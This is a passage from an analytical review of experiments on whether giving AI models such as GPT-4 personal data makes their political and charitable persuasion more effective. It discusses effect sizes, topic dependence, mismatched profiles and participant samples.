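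Studies differ in the kind of data they give the AI as well as the amount. Someone's age or party places her in a group, and the AI has to guess what people in that group find convincing. If she writes that she worries about her heating bills, the AI has to guess much less.

### Ten attributes and one message

Hackenburg and Margetts ran the most thorough test of the first kind of data. Their 8,587 American participants reported seven demographic attributes (age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation and location) and three political ones (party, ideology and political engagement). A web application inserted some of each person's answers into a prompt, and GPT-4 immediately wrote them a message of about 200 words arguing for one of four randomly chosen positions on political issues. Participants then answered five questions about how much they supported that position.

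The prompt for tailored messages described GPT-4 as a persuasion expert who specializes in microtargeting. It included instructions to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the person's attributes, without mentioning those attributes or revealing that the message was tailored. The prompt for generic messages described GPT-4 only as a persuasion expert writing to convince "a person". For mismatched messages, GPT-4 got the tailoring prompt with attributes the reader did not have.

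| Message | Chance of being assigned to it | Persuasive effect, averaged over the issues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16% | 6.20 points |
| Tailored to correct attributes | 64% | 4.83 points |
| Tailored to incorrect attributes | 10% | 3.12 points |
| No message (control group) | 10% | – |

The tailored messages did no better than the generic ones, and perhaps slightly worse. They beat the mismatched messages by 1.71 points, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.152). The generic messages beat the mismatched ones by 3.08 points, which is harder to attribute to chance (P = 0.016). If the researchers had left out the generic messages, their best estimate would have favoured personalization instead of going against it.

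Most participants were in the tailored group because the researchers also wanted to know whether more data would help. They gave GPT-4 one, three, five, seven or nine of each participant's attributes, chosen at random. Each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points (P = 0.20), and messages based on nine attributes were not detectably more persuasive than messages based on one (P = 0.805). Which attributes GPT-4 had also made no detectable difference (P = 0.689).

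This is a useful test because the extra attributes often included party or ideology, the ones campaigns care about most. If every attribute was equally likely to be chosen, a prompt with one attribute had a 20% chance of including at least one of these two. The chance was 53% with three attributes, 78% with five, and 100% with nine. If political identity were the valuable piece of information, the messages written with nine attributes should have been clearly more persuasive.

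The estimate leaves room for a modest benefit from using more attributes. An increase of 0.13 points per attribute adds up to about one point between one attribute and nine, with a confidence interval, calculated from the P value, of about −0.6 to 2.6 points. Even if the estimated increase is real, messages based on nine attributes would have had an effect of about 5.35 points, less than the 6.20 points for generic messages.

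### Three explanations for the missing gain

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations. One is that this kind of microtargeting doesn't work very well, because the most persuasive case for a policy rests on features that appeal to almost everyone. If so, a good argument for a carbon tax would work on both a churchgoer and an atheist, and knowing which of them is reading wouldn't help.

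Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 misunderstood the groups it was writing for. For example, it might assume that older churchgoers care most about tradition when they worry more about energy prices. The researchers cite an evaluation of nine language models and 22 American demographic groups in which no model accurately reproduced the groups' political opinions, even when told to answer as a member of the group.

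The remaining explanation is stereotyping. Developers train models like GPT-4 partly on people's judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some research suggests that this pushes a model toward the most common view in each group. GPT-4 could then be right about the average Democrat and still write something that puts off many Democrats, because they disagree with each other on a lot.

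If GPT-4 misread or stereotyped its audience, a better model or richer data might make tailoring more useful, but a better model won't help if the best argument is the same for everyone.

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on how well models of that period could predict people's views from their profiles. It used 751 votes on debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment from a defunct debating website, where users had recorded their demographics and said which side they agreed with before and after reading a debate. Four language models and a group of paid online workers tried to predict each voter's position (for, against or undecided) from the voter's profile.

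| Who predicted the voter's position before the debate | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| Online workers | 39.3% |
| GPT-4 | 42.8% |
| Classifier trained on other voters | 58.3% |

GPT-4 was about as good as the online workers, but neither was much better than guessing. GPT-4 beat random guessing by 9.5 percentage points. The classifier, a conventional statistical model, beat guessing by 25, which shows that voters' profiles contained much more information than GPT-4 extracted. However, the comparison favors the classifier, which had learned from other votes on the same issue and also used voters' stances on a list of major political questions. GPT-4's main test seems to have left those stances out.

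When the models also read the debate and predicted which side the voter would agree with afterwards, GPT-4 got 44.4% right and the online workers got 39.9%. This prediction is closer to what a persuader has to know, but it is still easier than predicting which of several arguments for the same side would move someone most.

These results make the second explanation plausible, because a persuader that can barely guess people's opinions from their profiles will probably struggle to guess which arguments they would like. But Rescala and colleagues tested models from 2023, and newer ones may read profiles better. The results also don't rule out the first explanation, since both could be true.

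### "When", not "if"

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz responded to the null result in a letter arguing that we need to understand "when", not "if", generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion. According to the reply by Hackenburg and Margetts, the letter's two main criticisms were that GPT-4 had hardly personalized the messages and that ten "simple sociodemographics" were too little information to tailor them. Rich psychological data, such as Matz and Teeny use in their own work, might have led to a different result.

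Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first criticism. Their own data showed only slight evidence that readers found the tailored messages more suited to people like themselves. They called the second criticism "puzzling". Decades of political science link party, race, age and gender to people's political attitudes and to how they receive messages. Campaigns also have this kind of information, but rarely have voters' personality test scores.

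The reply has a good point about what campaigns can use, but it doesn't quite answer the objection. Demographics can predict people's opinions very well without predicting which argument will work best on them. If Republicans started 30 points lower than Democrats in support for the carbon tax, but the jobs argument moved both groups by 6 points and the nature argument moved both by 4, party would strongly predict attitudes but wouldn't help a campaign choose between the two arguments.

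The experiments discussed so far give little reason to think that psychological data pass the same test. The personality experiments in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* mostly recorded ratings, preferences and hypothetical spending. In the *Tailored Truths* debates, the AI did worse on average with background facts and scores for five personality traits than without them, though 33 participants are too few to settle much.

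Other studies also provide evidence against thin data as the explanation for the null result. The largest gain on a political issue, roughly 6 percentage points, comes from the GPT-4 debates, in which Salvi and colleagues gave the model just six demographic and political attributes, less information than Hackenburg and Margetts included in many of their prompts. The large British study gave its models people's own opinions and reasons, which should be much more useful for choosing an argument, and found a gain of only 0.43 points. If the richness of the data were the main factor, we would expect the British study to have found the larger gain.

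The studies also differ in their topics, models and formats, so this isn't a clean comparison. A generic chatbot can also learn people's reasons during a conversation, which would reduce the measured benefit of a chatbot having them in advance. Still, too little data can't be a general explanation for why only some studies find a gain.

The two sides disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. In the same reply, Hackenburg and Margetts concluded that successful microtargeting may need richer data and more complex methods than many people had expected. Salvi and colleagues likewise expect stronger effects from personality traits and moral values, although they didn't test either. Whether such data would add much is still disputed. No single large experiment has yet compared how messages based on thin profiles, messages based on rich profiles and a good generic message affect attitudes.

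### Can extra information ever hurt?

Noels and colleagues would rather ask which method of personalization works best and how much it adds than whether personalization can help. They argue that the latter question is not very interesting because a persuader with personal data has strictly more options than one without, since it can always ignore the data and send the generic message. They suspect that the negative results reflect a poor understanding of how to personalize.

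The mathematical part of this is right for an ideal persuader, one that knows how well each message works on people with any given data. The data can't make such a persuader less effective, but they may not help, even if they contain some information about which message suits a person. In the earlier carbon-tax example, message A moved the young by 8 points and the old by 4, while message B moved them by 3 and 6. Sending A to everyone gave an average of 6 points. Now suppose the AI doesn't know anyone's age and has only a clue, such as a first name, that is right some of the time.

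| How often the clue is right | Average effect if the AI always follows it | Average effect if the AI follows it only when that helps |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 80% | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 100% | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |

Even when the clue is right 60% of the time, an ideal persuader would still send message A to everyone. An AI that follows the clue does worse than one that never had it.

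Real models are more like the AI in the middle column. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to use the attributes, so it could hardly ignore them. It also had no measurements of which messages work on whom, so it couldn't tell when a clue was too weak to follow. Their results, 4.83 points for tailored messages and 6.20 for generic ones, are consistent with this kind of loss, though the difference may be due to chance.

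The reward model in the large British study had more than 50,000 conversations from which to learn when personal details matter, yet giving it those details added less than one point. This makes a large, easily reached gain from a better method less likely, but doesn't rule one out. The claim that researchers haven't yet found the right method is hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any null result on the method used.

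Noels and colleagues also list evidence that personalization can work well, including conversations in which GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 21%. GPT-4 responded to each person's own account of what they believed. But the 21% is the effect of the whole conversation, so we can't tell from it how much smaller the effect would have been without that account. The survey also describes an experiment during a Polish presidential election in which removing the personalization made no difference.

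### Did tailoring change the text?

If a model receives someone's profile but writes what it would have written anyway, the experiment hasn't tested personalization. Researchers have checked for this by asking readers, comparing the texts, and looking at what happens when the profile is wrong.

Hackenburg and Margetts asked participants whether the message would be most persuasive to someone very different from them in politics and demographics, someone very similar, or someone in between. People who got a correctly tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely to answer "somewhat similar" than people who got a generic one, and 4.4 points more likely than people who got a mismatched one. People who got a mismatched message were 2.8 points more likely to answer "very different" than people who got a correctly tailored one. These differences are statistically clear but small. Most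 people thought their message would appeal to all sorts of readers.

This is the evidence behind the criticism that the messages were barely personalized. But the prompt told GPT-4 to hide the tailoring, which may be why readers hardly noticed it. The researchers had good reason to hide it, because people tend to think less of a message once they know it was aimed at them. However, the check can't distinguish well-hidden tailoring from very little tailoring.

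Mismatched messages were only half as persuasive as generic ones, which suggests that GPT-4 did change something important in response to the attributes. If it had ignored them, wrong attributes would have done no harm. But part of the loss could come from the tailoring prompt itself, whether or not the attributes were right. For example, GPT-4 may have replaced its best general argument with one that seemed more personal. An experiment could separate the two effects by using the tailoring prompt with facts that are true of nearly everyone.

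Argyle and colleagues compared the generic and tailored messages directly. They gave GPT-4 more background information than the previous experiment did, including people's income and marital status, and told it not to mention these details. They then converted each message into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning (an embedding) and plotted the results so that similar messages appeared close together. The generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters, so the profiles and prompts did change the writing.

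The researchers then had GPT-4o summarize each text's main argument in one sentence, and repeated the analysis with the summaries. This time the generic and tailored messages overlapped strongly, so GPT-4 had apparently made much the same case in different words. But a one-sentence summary may leave out the examples and details where tailoring is most likely to appear, so the arguments may have differed more than the plot suggests.

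Argyle and colleagues welcomed the overlap because they could isolate the effect of customizing a message only if the arguments were of similar quality in every group. But the overlap also limits what we can conclude from their null result. In the carbon-tax examples, tailoring works by sending different arguments to different people. If GPT-4 gave everyone the same argument in different wording, the experiment shows that rewording adds little, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of choosing another argument.

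In the GPT-4 debates, Salvi and colleagues found that the model's writing style hardly changed when it had personal data. They measured the texts' length and readability, and used software to count words linked to psychological categories, such as analytical thinking or emotional tone. With or without personal data, GPT-4 wrote quite differently from the human debaters.

This leaves the gain in those debates unexplained. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used the data to decide which issues to bring up, though they say the question is still very open. For example, it might have argued about the cost of school uniforms with one person and about discipline with another. The software wouldn't detect this, because both arguments could be equally analytical and easy to read.

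If they are right, the two experiments fit together fairly well, because personal data helped only where GPT-4 changed its arguments and not just its wording. But nobody has shown that the arguments in the debates changed. Salvi and colleagues have published the debates, so other researchers could check by applying the summary method to them. If the summaries with and without personal data were as similar as those in the American message experiments, the 6-point gain would seem more likely to come from chance, or from telling only the personalized GPT-4 to be persuasive.

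### Donation appeals for the wrong person

The two experiments by Caffier and colleagues also test what happens when the profile is wrong. They sorted Americans into 24 groups by age (three bands), gender, politics (left or right) and religion (religious or not). GPT-4.5 and human writers then wrote posts of up to 280 characters for six cancer charities. Each participant saw six posts on one page, one for each charity. Three were written by AI and three by humans, and each set of three had a generic post, a post for the participant's own group and a post for the opposite group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would also see posts written for young, left-leaning women who aren't religious.

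Participants could divide any part of their ten-cent bonus among the charities. They also rated how persuasive each post was and marked it with "like", "neutral" or "dislike". The human writers in Study 1 were 16 students and graduates trained in behavioural science. In Study 2 they were 164 ordinary Americans who wrote the personalized posts for their own demographic group, and the ten most successful posts each earned their writer $10. The AI's posts were the same in both studies.

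In Study 1, personalized posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, but mismatched posts raised less. Among donors, personalized posts received 3.8 percentage points more of the money than mismatched ones (interval 0.3 to 7.3). In Study 2, personalized posts did best.

| Study 2 outcome | Generic | Personalized | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus per post, all writers | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
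| Rated persuasiveness from 1 to 7, AI posts | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Rated persuasiveness from 1 to 7, human posts | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |
| Average reaction from −1 to 1, AI posts | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Average reaction from −1 to 1, human posts | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

A personalized post raised 2.6 percentage points more of the bonus than a generic one (P = 0.010), or about a quarter of a cent. That is nearly 25% more than the generic post raised, but it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the AI, because the donation figures combine human and AI posts. The analysis showed no sign that personalization worked differently for the two. The AI's posts were the same as in Study 1, so something else must explain why there was a gain in Study 2. It could be chance, but Caffier and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the human writers were now addressing people like themselves.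 If so, much of the gain came from the human writers' understanding of their audience.

People rated GPT-4.5's personalized and generic posts almost the same and liked them about equally often, so there is no sign that its tailoring helped. They did rate its mismatched posts lower, which did not happen with human-written posts in either study. GPT-4.5 must therefore have tailored its posts in ways that readers could sense, even within 280 characters. These lower ratings are the best evidence that the AI used the data, because Caffier and colleagues compared the wording of human and AI posts in detail but did not compare personalized posts with generic ones.

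The researchers advise fundraisers to use generic appeals unless they trust their data, because mismatched appeals may backfire. But only Study 1 provides evidence that mismatched posts cost a charity money. In Study 2, they raised almost exactly as much as generic ones. All the charities were also competing for the same ten cents, so a personalized post could have done well by taking money from the other five. In that case, personalizing every appeal might not raise more in total.

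### Data from the body

In their virtual-reality experiment, Wei and colleagues gave a chatbot data on changes in people's heart rate and pupil size, which people can't easily report themselves. After each answer, the adaptive version of the chatbot received measurements of how much both had varied during that turn, along with the person's resting averages. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt without mentioning the signals.

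Before this experiment, the researchers checked whether the chatbot would use such data. They collected 63 statements from five people, along with heart-rate data and the emotion each person reported. They then generated replies with and without the signals, and with and without an instruction to use them. Four researchers judged whether each reply adapted to the person's emotion, without knowing how it had been generated.

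| What the chatbot received | Replies judged to adapt to emotion |
|---|---|
| Signals and an instruction to use them | 251 of 252 |
| Instruction alone | 38 of 252 |
| Signals alone | 7 of 252 |
| Neither | 18 of 252 |

None of the other experiments checks so clearly whether the AI used its data. Giving the chatbot the signals had no visible effect by itself, and the chatbot adapted reliably only when it was also told to. So an AI can have personal data and make no apparent use of it, though the result may not apply to data such as age or party, which a model can interpret more easily than a number for pupil variation.

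In the main experiment, people's opinions moved toward the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with the adaptive version and 12 of 46 with the ordinary one. The odds of movement were 3.2 times as high with the adaptive version (interval 1.5 to 6.8). On average, the adaptive version moved opinions 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale, or about 9.5 percentage points. That is more than the gain in the GPT-4 debates and over 20 times the gain in the British study, but with only 24 participants, the interval is wide, from 1 to 18 percentage points.

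The adaptive chatbot also asked questions less often. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the ordinary version, and its conversations were slightly shorter. It may have been more persuasive because it asserted more and asked less. In that case, anyone could get the same benefit without sensors by telling a chatbot to ask fewer questions.

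The main experiment can't rule this out because the ordinary version lacked both the signals and the instructions to adapt. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two, and they don't claim that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. A stricter test would keep the instructions but give the chatbot signals, such as heartbeat, recorded from somebody else. If it persuaded people just as well, their own data would not explain the effect.

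## Does the gain depend on the topic?

The same data about the same people could make an AI much more persuasive on one topic and no more persuasive on another. One reason is that support can't rise above 100. In the carbon-tax example, message A moves the young by 8 points and the old by 4, while message B moves them by 3 and 6. Tailoring adds 1 point over sending everyone message A, as long as support starts well below 100. If everyone already rated the tax at 95, nobody could move more than 5 points, so message A would average 4.5 points and the tailored messages 5, halving the gain. If everyone started at 96, message A alone would take them all to 100, and tailoring would add nothing.

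Researchers call this a ceiling effect. Firm opinions can have a similar result in the middle of the scale, because someone who has argued about a policy for twenty years may not move from 60.

The other reason is effect heterogeneity, meaning that the same argument affects different people differently, which may be greater on some issues than on others. A carbon tax affects wages, nature and energy bills, so different people may well respond to different arguments. But there may be only one good argument for abolishing the penny, so personalization may add less on that issue.

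The effect of the generic message helps to tell these explanations apart. If it hardly changes anyone's views, those views may be too hard to change for tailoring to help. If it changes views a lot and tailoring still adds nothing, the same argument may be best for nearly everyone, or the AI may be bad at choosing an argument for each person.

### Thirty debate propositions

Salvi and colleagues began with 60 candidate propositions and had 20 American online workers rate each one from 1 to 5 for agreement, knowledge and how easy it would be to debate. They dropped the ten with the most one-sided opinions, then the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. For each remaining topic they calculated the strength of opinion:

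strength = average over raters of |3 − agreement rating|

A neutral answer of 3 adds nothing to the score, and an answer of 1 or 5 adds the maximum of 2. The researchers then sorted the 30 topics into low-, medium- and high-strength groups of ten.

A high strength score doesn't necessarily mean that people have little room to move toward their opponent. A proposition that splits people evenly between 1 and 5 scores 2, the same as one that everybody strongly supports. Assigning sides at random also gives people the same average room to move, wherever they start. Someone who rates school uniforms at 5 can move four points toward her opponent if she argues for them and none if she argues against them, an average of two. Someone who starts at 3 can move two points either way. Any difference between the groups would therefore have to come from something else, such as how firmly people hold their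 opinions.

The groups may not measure firmness very well either. Abortion and the death penalty are in the low-strength group, while school uniforms and arts education are in the high-strength one. In the working paper, the groups correlated "very poorly" with the strength of opinion that debaters reported. A topic's group also made little difference to whether debaters changed their answers. Knowledge seemed to matter more. Each extra point in a topic's average knowledge rating was associated with about 73% lower odds that a debater would change her answer in either direction.

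GPT-4 with personal data had a large and statistically significant advantage over human opponents on low- and medium-strength topics. For high-strength topics, Salvi and colleagues estimated 64.2% higher odds of greater agreement, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1% (P = 0.14). This result doesn't show that personalized AI works less well against strong opinions.

Each group contains only a third of the debates, so its estimate is much less precise than the overall one. On the logarithmic scale, the interval for the high-strength group is 1.8 times as wide as the interval for all topics. An estimate of 81.2%, the overall figure, would not have been significant in this group (P of about 0.08). If the true advantage were 81.2% in all three groups and each estimate were this imprecise, all three would be significant only about 8% of the time.

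Testing whether the effect is smaller for strong opinions requires comparing the topic groups with each other. To produce the overall figure, the two groups with weaker opinions would need to average roughly 90% higher odds. The odds ratio for high-strength topics would then be about 0.86 times the ratio for the other two groups, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.9, so the advantage could be much smaller or much larger on high-strength topics. In the analysis Salvi's team originally planned, which had no group of humans with personal data, the advantage was significant in all three topic groups.

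All of these figures compare personalized GPT-4 with humans, so they don't measure the gain from personalization. The main article doesn't compare GPT-4 with and without personal data within each group, and such a comparison would be unreliable anyway. If personalization raised the odds by 49% in every group, a comparison within a single group would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

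### Four issues and four conclusions

Hackenburg and Margetts reported results separately for each of their four issues. The effects in this table are in percentage points, and the P values are for the comparison of tailored messages with generic ones.

| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Difference | Mismatched | What a study of this issue alone might have concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | +1.65 (P = 0.171) | 8.03 | Tailoring has no clear benefit, and wrong data work as well as right data |
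| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | −4.65 (P < 0.001) | 4.21 | Tailoring backfires |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 8.37 | −2.75 (P < 0.042) | 0.96 | Tailoring loses a third of the effect, and wrong data lose nearly all of it |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | −0.66 (P = 0.547) | 0.14 | GPT-4 can't persuade anyone |

The overall finding of no detectable gain therefore combines two clear losses, a possible gain and an issue on which nothing worked. The effect of tailoring varies more between issues than chance would normally produce. If we estimate the uncertainty of each issue's effect from its P value, Cochran's *Q* is at least 13, whereas chance alone would give about 3. This is probably the best evidence that the effect of tailoring an AI's messages depends on the topic.

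The contrast between privacy and China comes mostly from the generic messages. The tailored messages were about equally persuasive on both issues, but the generic message on China was the most persuasive of all. Perhaps there was one very good argument for that position, and GPT-4 replaced it with weaker ones when tailoring the message. That would make sense if readers differed little in which arguments persuade them on that issue, but nobody has checked which arguments the messages used.

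The result can also depend on the combination of topic and comparison. On NATO, tailored messages beat mismatched ones by 4.66 points (P < 0.001), so a team that studied only NATO and had no generic messages would have reported a clear success for personalization. The same comparison on digital privacy would have shown no difference.

Hackenburg and Margetts note that support for renewable energy was extremely high to begin with, which may be why no message on that topic had a detectable effect (a ceiling effect). On digital privacy, GPT-4 argued against stronger rights, and a single message raised support for that position by nearly 50% in relative terms. Since the increase was 6 to 8 points, support must have started at around 15 out of 100, which left plenty of room for it to rise.

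However, tailoring wasn't reliably more useful when there was more room to change people's views. Compared with the generic message, tailoring reduced persuasion most on China, where the generic message moved people by nearly 12 points.

The value of extra data may also vary by topic. On digital privacy, each additional attribute added an estimated 0.35 points (P = 0.066), whereas on NATO it subtracted an estimated 0.27 (P = 0.205). Researchers who studied only privacy might have called the benefit of more data promising.

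### Evidence from ads that AI did not write

Studies of ordinary political messages can show whether people differ enough for tailoring to work, without depending on how well an AI understands them. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found that the advantage of microtargeting depended on the issue, a result that Hackenburg and Margetts cite.

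The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a test with more than 5,000 participants. The researchers first used surveys to find which messages worked on whom. They then compared messages targeted by combinations of age, gender and party with a random choice from the same messages and, as a stricter comparison, with the single message that had done best in the surveys.

Microtargeting had an advantage on immigration, but its benefit varied substantially between the experiment's two main policies. The benefit was smaller still in a second experiment, which tested a less common kind of campaign. So even a sender with good evidence about which message suits which person can gain much more on one issue than on another. GPT-4 had no such evidence in Hackenburg and Margetts's study, so their null result doesn't rule out a gain from well-tested messages on the same issues.

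Targeting by one attribute had an advantage, but targeting by several was no better than targeting by one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". He seems to have meant that the extra attributes added nothing. This could happen if people's reactions to an issue depend mainly on one attribute, such as party.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) found much less variation. It reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 American presidential campaign, with 49 real ads and 34,000 people. Each week, participants watched either campaign ads or a car-insurance ad, assigned at random, then said what they thought of the candidates. On average, an ad moved opinions of its target by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2% of the range. The effects were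 similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for people inside and outside the most contested states.

One partial exception was that ads on the Democratic side moved Democrats by 0.106 points, while ads on the Republican side moved Democrats by −0.026. Republicans responded about equally to both. But a campaign can't make much use of this difference, because Hillary Clinton's team would not send Republicans ads for Donald Trump. The campaign needs to know whether different arguments for Clinton work best on different people.

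Coppock and colleagues call the variation in effects small, and it is small for someone hoping to find ads with very large effects, but less obviously so beside the gains in dispute here. When they split participants by party and state, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects on candidate favourability was 0.15 points, or 3.8% of the scale's range. As a share of the scale, that is almost nine times the 0.43-point gain in the large British study. Tailoring can't exploit all of this variation, because some of it comes from ads that were better or worse for everyone and from people who were easier to persuade whichever ad they saw. But the experiments didn't test personality, moral values or interest in politics, so people may also have differed in ways the researchers could not see.

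The two sets of results are compatible if some policy issues leave more room for different arguments than others, and ads about famous presidential candidates leave little. In a working paper that tested five real ads against Joe Biden, Harukawa (2021) found some support for the idea that targeting works better when people's opinions have room to change. He trained an algorithm on people's responses in the first stage, then used it to choose ads for people in the second. Targeting had no significant average effect on people who identified with a party. Among unaligned people who had not yet voted, it increased dislike of Biden by 8.7 percentage points. This effect is large, but it appeared in only one subgroup. As with the high-strength debate topics, a significant result in one group and a null result in another don't show that the groups differ.

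### How the choice of topics affects the average

If the gain varies between topics, a study with few topics could find a large gain or a loss just because of the ones it happened to use. The four issues in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment give a rough idea of how much this matters. After we allow for sampling error, the true gain seems to vary between them with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If other political issues vary as much, the average gain in a random set of topics would usually fall within these distances of the average for all topics:

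| Study | Topics | How far the luck of the draw could shift the average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | 2, immigration and school education | 3.2 points |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 4 | 2.3 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | 30 | 0.8 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 707 | 0.2 points |

Four issues are too few to estimate the variation well, so the true figures could easily be half or double these. Still, chance in the choice of topics could plausibly explain why tailoring helps on one small set of issues but not on another, such as the pair Argyle and colleagues used.

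The debates and the British study both used many topics, so chance in which topics were selected can't explain much of the gap between their results. The debates found a gain of roughly 6 points and the British study found 0.43, but with 30 propositions, chance would shift the average by less than a point. Topics could explain more of the gap only if the researchers had chosen systematically different kinds.

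The choice of topics may have increased the gain from personalization in the study by Salvi's team. They wanted propositions broad enough for people to focus on whatever aspects resonated with them, and they excluded questions that needed research or data, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. A broad proposition can be argued in many different ways, so the AI can choose an argument to suit each person. That choice matters more when GPT-4 has only one or two sentences to make its case. In the British conversations, the AI could present many arguments, so it didn't have to choose between them as carefully.

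Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first ten issues from opinion polls, balancing liberal and conservative positions and looking for moderate initial support so that opinions had room to move in either direction. For the other 697, they collected topics from the polling company YouGov's website and had GPT-4o propose more positions across 15 policy areas, then removed unsuitable ones. They did not screen this larger set for moderate support, so some issues may have started with support too high to rise much.

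Ceiling effects don't seem to explain the small gain, though. The first conversation in Study 1 covered the ten issues with moderate support, and personal data changed the persuasive effect there by 0.06 points with one group of models and −0.06 with the other. Across the three studies, the average persuasive effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position and 9.4 among all participants. If the gain from personalization grew in the same proportion, it would rise from 0.43 to only about 0.7 points.

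Personalization may help more with consumer products than with policies, because it can change what the reader imagines buying as well as the argument for it. An ad for a weekend in Rome can offer nightlife to one person and museums to another, while a carbon tax is the same policy for everyone. In the experiments by Matz and colleagues, personalized ads had a detectable advantage for Rome but not for sneakers. The difference between the two products could be due to chance, though, so it isn't good evidence that personalization works better for holidays than for shoes.

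### What an average over 707 issues can hide

The British average is good evidence about political issues in general, because no single topic has much influence on it. It is less useful to a campaign that cares about one issue. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean any of these:

- personal data adds 0.43 points on every issue
- it adds 6 points on about 7% of issues and nothing on the rest
- it adds 4 points on half the issues and takes away about 3.1 on the other half

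The last pattern may look unlikely, but the range is similar to the one between digital privacy and China sanctions.

About 77,000 participations were spread over 707 issues, an average of around 109 per issue. That is only enough to estimate the gain on a typical issue to within about 6 points in either direction, so a list of the issues with the largest gains would consist mostly of issues whose estimates were high by chance.

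The researchers could still estimate how much the gain varies across issues without measuring it accurately on any one of them. They would calculate the gain for each issue and check whether the gains vary more than they would by chance. With this many issues, a true standard deviation of about 1.5 points would probably be detectable, and the 2.3 points suggested by the earlier experiment should be easy to detect. The main results combine all the issues into one gain, so they don't show whether the gain depends on the issue.

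Recent reviews don't settle whether the gain depends on the topic either. Hölbling and colleagues list how tailoring interacts with subject area as a question for future research. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effects of deceptive AI arguments varied with people's prior position, knowledge of the topic and involvement in it. The arguments' persuasiveness could vary in these ways even if personal data added the same amount on every topic.

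## Do the participants and the setting change the result?

Most people in these experiments take online surveys for money. They agreed to take part in research and knew that researchers would see their answers. None of this applies to a voter who gets an unexpected text message about the carbon tax and may delete it after reading a few words.

| Study | Participants | Make-up of the sample | Terms |
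|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Prolific workers in the US | 69% under 45 | $3.15 for a session of about 16 minutes |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Prolific workers in the US | Native English speakers, balanced by sex, leaning liberal and Democratic | Had to pass attention checks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Online workers in the UK | Adults | Fixed fee after two turns of conversation |
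| Argyle and colleagues | CloudResearch panel in the US | Close to the census on gender, age and race, with as many Republicans as Democrats | $3 |

Researchers pay people to take part and often exclude those who fail attention checks. In Studies 1a, 1b and 2 of *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues excluded 44 of the 827 people they recruited for this reason. The British participants had slightly more freedom, since they could leave after two turns and keep the fee, but they stayed for seven on average.

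Random assignment makes the comparison within each study fair, but it doesn't make two studies comparable with each other. Suppose tailoring adds 3 points among conservatives and nothing among liberals. The average gain would be 0.6 points in a study whose participants are 20% conservative and 1.5 points in one with an even split, and both results would be correct for the people studied.

### Similar people, different results

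The studies by Salvi's team and by Hackenburg and Margetts both tested GPT-4 on Americans recruited through Prolific, less than a year apart, but only Salvi's team found that personal data made it more persuasive. The type of participant probably doesn't explain the difference. Argyle's team, with a politically balanced sample, got much the same result as Hackenburg and Margetts did with a Democratic-leaning one.

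The British study used a different population, and nationality may affect how easily people change their minds. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points toward Kamala Harris, but moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. Those figures measure overall persuasion rather than the effect of personalization, and the elections and candidates also differed.

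Differences between the participants could explain the gap between 6 points and 0.43 points only if the two samples were very unlike each other. For example, if personal data added 10 points for one kind of person and nothing for anyone else, that kind of person would have to make up 60% of the American debaters and only about 4% of the British participants. A group that responsive should also stand out when researchers split their samples by age, party or education.

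### Age and party

Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant differences in the effect of microtargeting by gender, education, political affiliation, political engagement or religion. However, tailored messages were significantly more persuasive to people aged 46 or over than to younger people.

This result could easily be a false positive. If none of the six traits made a difference and the tests were independent, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁶). The finding would also be less interesting if older people were easier to persuade with any message, personalized or not.

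Even if personalization does work better on older people, that makes the disagreement between studies harder to explain. Only about 31% of the people in the GPT-4 debates were 45 or older. Argyle's sample roughly matched the census on age, so it must have had a larger share of older people and should have shown the larger gain, but it showed no clear gain.

Argyle and colleagues instead grouped participants by their initial opinion on the issue. Some groups were easier to persuade than others, but within a group, the differences between types of message were generally not significant. Some of these groups were small. Among people who started with liberal views on school education, 49 read the generic message and 63 read the tailored one. If their answers varied as much as everyone else's, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 points or more, compared with 1.5 in the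 full sample. The results are therefore evidence against a large benefit from tailoring in any one group, but the study could have missed a small one.

### What participants know about the AI

The British participants knew in advance they would be talking to an AI, according to Vanguard. Salvi's team revealed the opponent's identity only after the debate and told participants that their goal was not to spot an AI. But about three in four people who faced GPT-4 recognized it as an AI, so in practice the two groups knew similar things about their opponents.

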